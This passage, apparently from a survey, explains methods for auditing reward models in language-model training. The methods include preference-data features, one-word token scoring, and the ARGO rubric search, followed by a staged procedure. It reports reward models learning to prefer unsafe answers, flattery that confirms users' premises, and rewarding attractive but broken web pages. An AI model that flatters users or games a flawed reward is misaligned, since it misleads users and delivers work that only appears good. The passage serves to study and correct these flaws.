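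The method also identifies which pairs cause the problem, so a developer can correct them. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where the anti-refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety items rose from 8.9%, far below chance, to 46.2%, while its accuracy on the other categories stayed within the margin of error. This is good evidence that training on the original labels had made the model prefer unsafe answers, but weaker evidence that the correction had no side effects, because those safety items reward only refusals. Testing on both halves of XSTest would show whether the corrected model had also started to prefer refusing harmless requests.

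A feature can be misleading unless you also read the examples. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, but a reward model might still learn to give it low scores where it does matter.

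The features can also miss much of what a reward model learns. In predicting people's choices, they achieved 93% of a reward model's improvement over chance on LMArena, but only 30% on Bai and colleagues' data. Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. The method would therefore be poor at detecting that a reward model neglects correctness.

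Finding the features does not require labels, so a team can do it before paying annotators. If no pair of responses differs in some quality, a reward model cannot learn from annotators' choices to reward that quality. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a similar aim, but prompts a language model to propose principles from individual pairs. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, none of its principles captured LMArena users' preference for unsafe responses.

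### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model can score any text, including text that no policy would write. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* to test ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

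Scoring takes little computation, roughly two calculations per parameter for each token. If the prompt and answer total 20 tokens, the largest model needs about $2.8\times10^{17}$ calculations, which would take about 46 minutes on a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ calculations a second.

Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The Gemma model with 2 billion parameters scored "love" highest and gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored "freedom" highest and fragments of computer code lowest. Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training had more influence on the Gemma model and helpfulness training on the Llama model.

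Words for minority groups also scored very low. In the Llama model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score, below "jihadists". To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. "Black people" came about 200th out of roughly 7,500 items in the human ranking, but its average rank across the models was 6,591. Christian and colleagues think that such terms appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of harmlessness data. They could not check this because developers document their training data poorly. Running the same search on reward models trained with and without harmlessness data would test this directly.

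The other biases were less specific to any one objective. All ten models tended to score common words higher than rare ones when prompted for the "best" thing, and seven did when prompted for the "worst". With positive prompts, most models also distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. Christian and colleagues worry that asking annotators which response is better, instead of which is worse, may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses.

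A one-word answer to an odd question is unlike ordinary use, and a word that is offensive as an answer to "greatest thing ever" can be appropriate in other contexts. The website's users are also not a representative sample. The search is most useful for finding possible problems that a team can then test for in full responses.

### Finding a rubric that imitates the reward model

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method from OpenAI called ARGO that works with full responses. It searches for a written rubric that makes a language-model judge reproduce a reward model's preferences:

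$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{judge}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,\text{rubric})\big)\Big].$$

If the reward model gives the first response an 80% chance of winning and the judge gives it 60%, the divergence is 0.09. If the judge gives it 20%, the divergence is 0.83, so a rubric that leads the judge to prefer the other response scores much worse than one that leads it to a weaker preference for the same response.

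In each round, a language model writes several rubrics, and the judge applies each one to pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning then makes the rubrics with the best agreement more likely. ARGO also adds notes to the next prompt about what worked.

Sodhi and colleagues ran ARGO on two chat reward models, one trained on the preferences of a general population similar to ChatGPT's users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The general population's rubric put relevance and concrete output ahead of accuracy, and described such output as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured answers that accept the user's premise and confidently confirm it. The experts' rubric favoured accuracy, short refusals and direct answers, and penalised invented details. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on the general population's preferences could amplify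 flattery like that seen in GPT-4o.

A third reward model, trained on people's judgements of how web pages looked, scored an attractive page with broken buttons above a plainer one. Its rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. This is not surprising given the training data, but a policy trained on that score alone would get little reward for making the buttons work.

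The rubrics are only approximate descriptions. On the general population's data, the judge using the rubric agreed with the reward model on about 76% of held-out pairs. It would also agree on some pairs without a rubric, so the 76% should be compared with its agreement rate in that case. The two populations also saw different prompts and responses, which may explain some of the contrast between their rubrics. A team can test a suspicious rubric line directly, for example by rewriting answers to question the user's premise, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the reward model's scores fall.

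ARGO learns one rubric for a whole domain, so it can miss a preference that applies only to certain requests. It may also use the most compute of these checks, since the search ran for up to 1,000 reinforcement learning steps.

### What one model cannot show

The checks differ in what they need and what they can find:

| Check | What it needs | Can it find an objective nobody listed? | What it can easily miss |
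|---|---|---|---|
| Category scores | A reward model and test items | No | Conflicts the designers left out |
| Features of the feedback | Preference data | Yes | Correctness |
| One-word answers | A reward model | Yes | Qualities of longer responses |
| ARGO | A reward model, response pairs and a judge | Yes | Preferences limited to certain requests |

A search over listed objectives could not have found the low scores for minority groups unless someone had thought to list them. But the last three checks are better at finding what a reward model rewards or penalises than what it ignores. If a rubric does not mention privacy, for example, a reader has to notice the omission. Siththaranjan and colleagues' test for hidden context has a related limit, because it can detect a mixture of objectives without identifying them.

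If a reward model neglects factuality, none of the checks shows how much performance on other objectives the team would have to give up to improve it. Estimating that loss requires training at least a second model for comparison. The comparison gives only an upper limit, because a third model might reach the same factuality with a smaller loss.

In Malik and colleagues' results, most of the apparent trade-off between factuality and focus came from the choice of data. A team comparing only the Skywork and Tulu models would conclude that gaining 12.9 points of factuality means losing 16.1 points of focus. But the model trained on both datasets gained 11.8 points of factuality over the Skywork model and lost only 1.6 of focus. It also lost five points on maths, though that could be noise, as there were only 183 maths questions.

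### A staged procedure

These results suggest that working in the order below would take fewer resources. This is an inference, and none of the studies discussed here tested the procedure as a whole.

The team begins with an audit. It scores the reward model by type of request, including requests that deserve an answer and those that deserve a refusal. It also extracts the features of the preference data and looks at the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. If the audit finds bad labels, as on LMArena, the team corrects them before searching, since a search over a faulty scorer would map the wrong trade-off.

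Next, the team trains one or two contrasting reward models. It might train one model per objective, or change only the share of the data that concerns the neglected objective. It then scores the same responses with each model and collects the pairs they rank differently. Two models trained on identical data with different random seeds will also disagree on some pairs, so the team needs to measure that rate as a baseline. If contrasting models disagree on 12% of pairs and repeated runs disagree on 10%, the team has little to investigate.

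Where the disagreement is larger, the team trains a combined model. If the combined model comes close to the better specialist on every type of request, as Malik and colleagues' model nearly did on factuality and focus, the team doesn't need to search further. Otherwise, the team searches over the objectives that still conflict. If only two of five objectives conflict, the team could fix the weights on the other three and vary the balance between those two in 11 runs, instead of the 1,001 that a full grid would need.

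The team still has to measure each objective while it trains the policy, because a sound reward model can produce a one-sided policy. Lu and Jiang's covariance check may give some warning, but it missed several of the declines in their experiments.

The procedure's main weakness is that contrasting models can have the same flaw. In Christian and colleagues' comparison, two reward models ordered about 78% of item pairs the same way on average, while a reward model and the human ranking agreed on only about 65%. (These percentages come from average rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.29, ignoring ties.) Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The audit should include judgements from people who did not supply the training labels, and the team should repeat it on the trained policy's responses.
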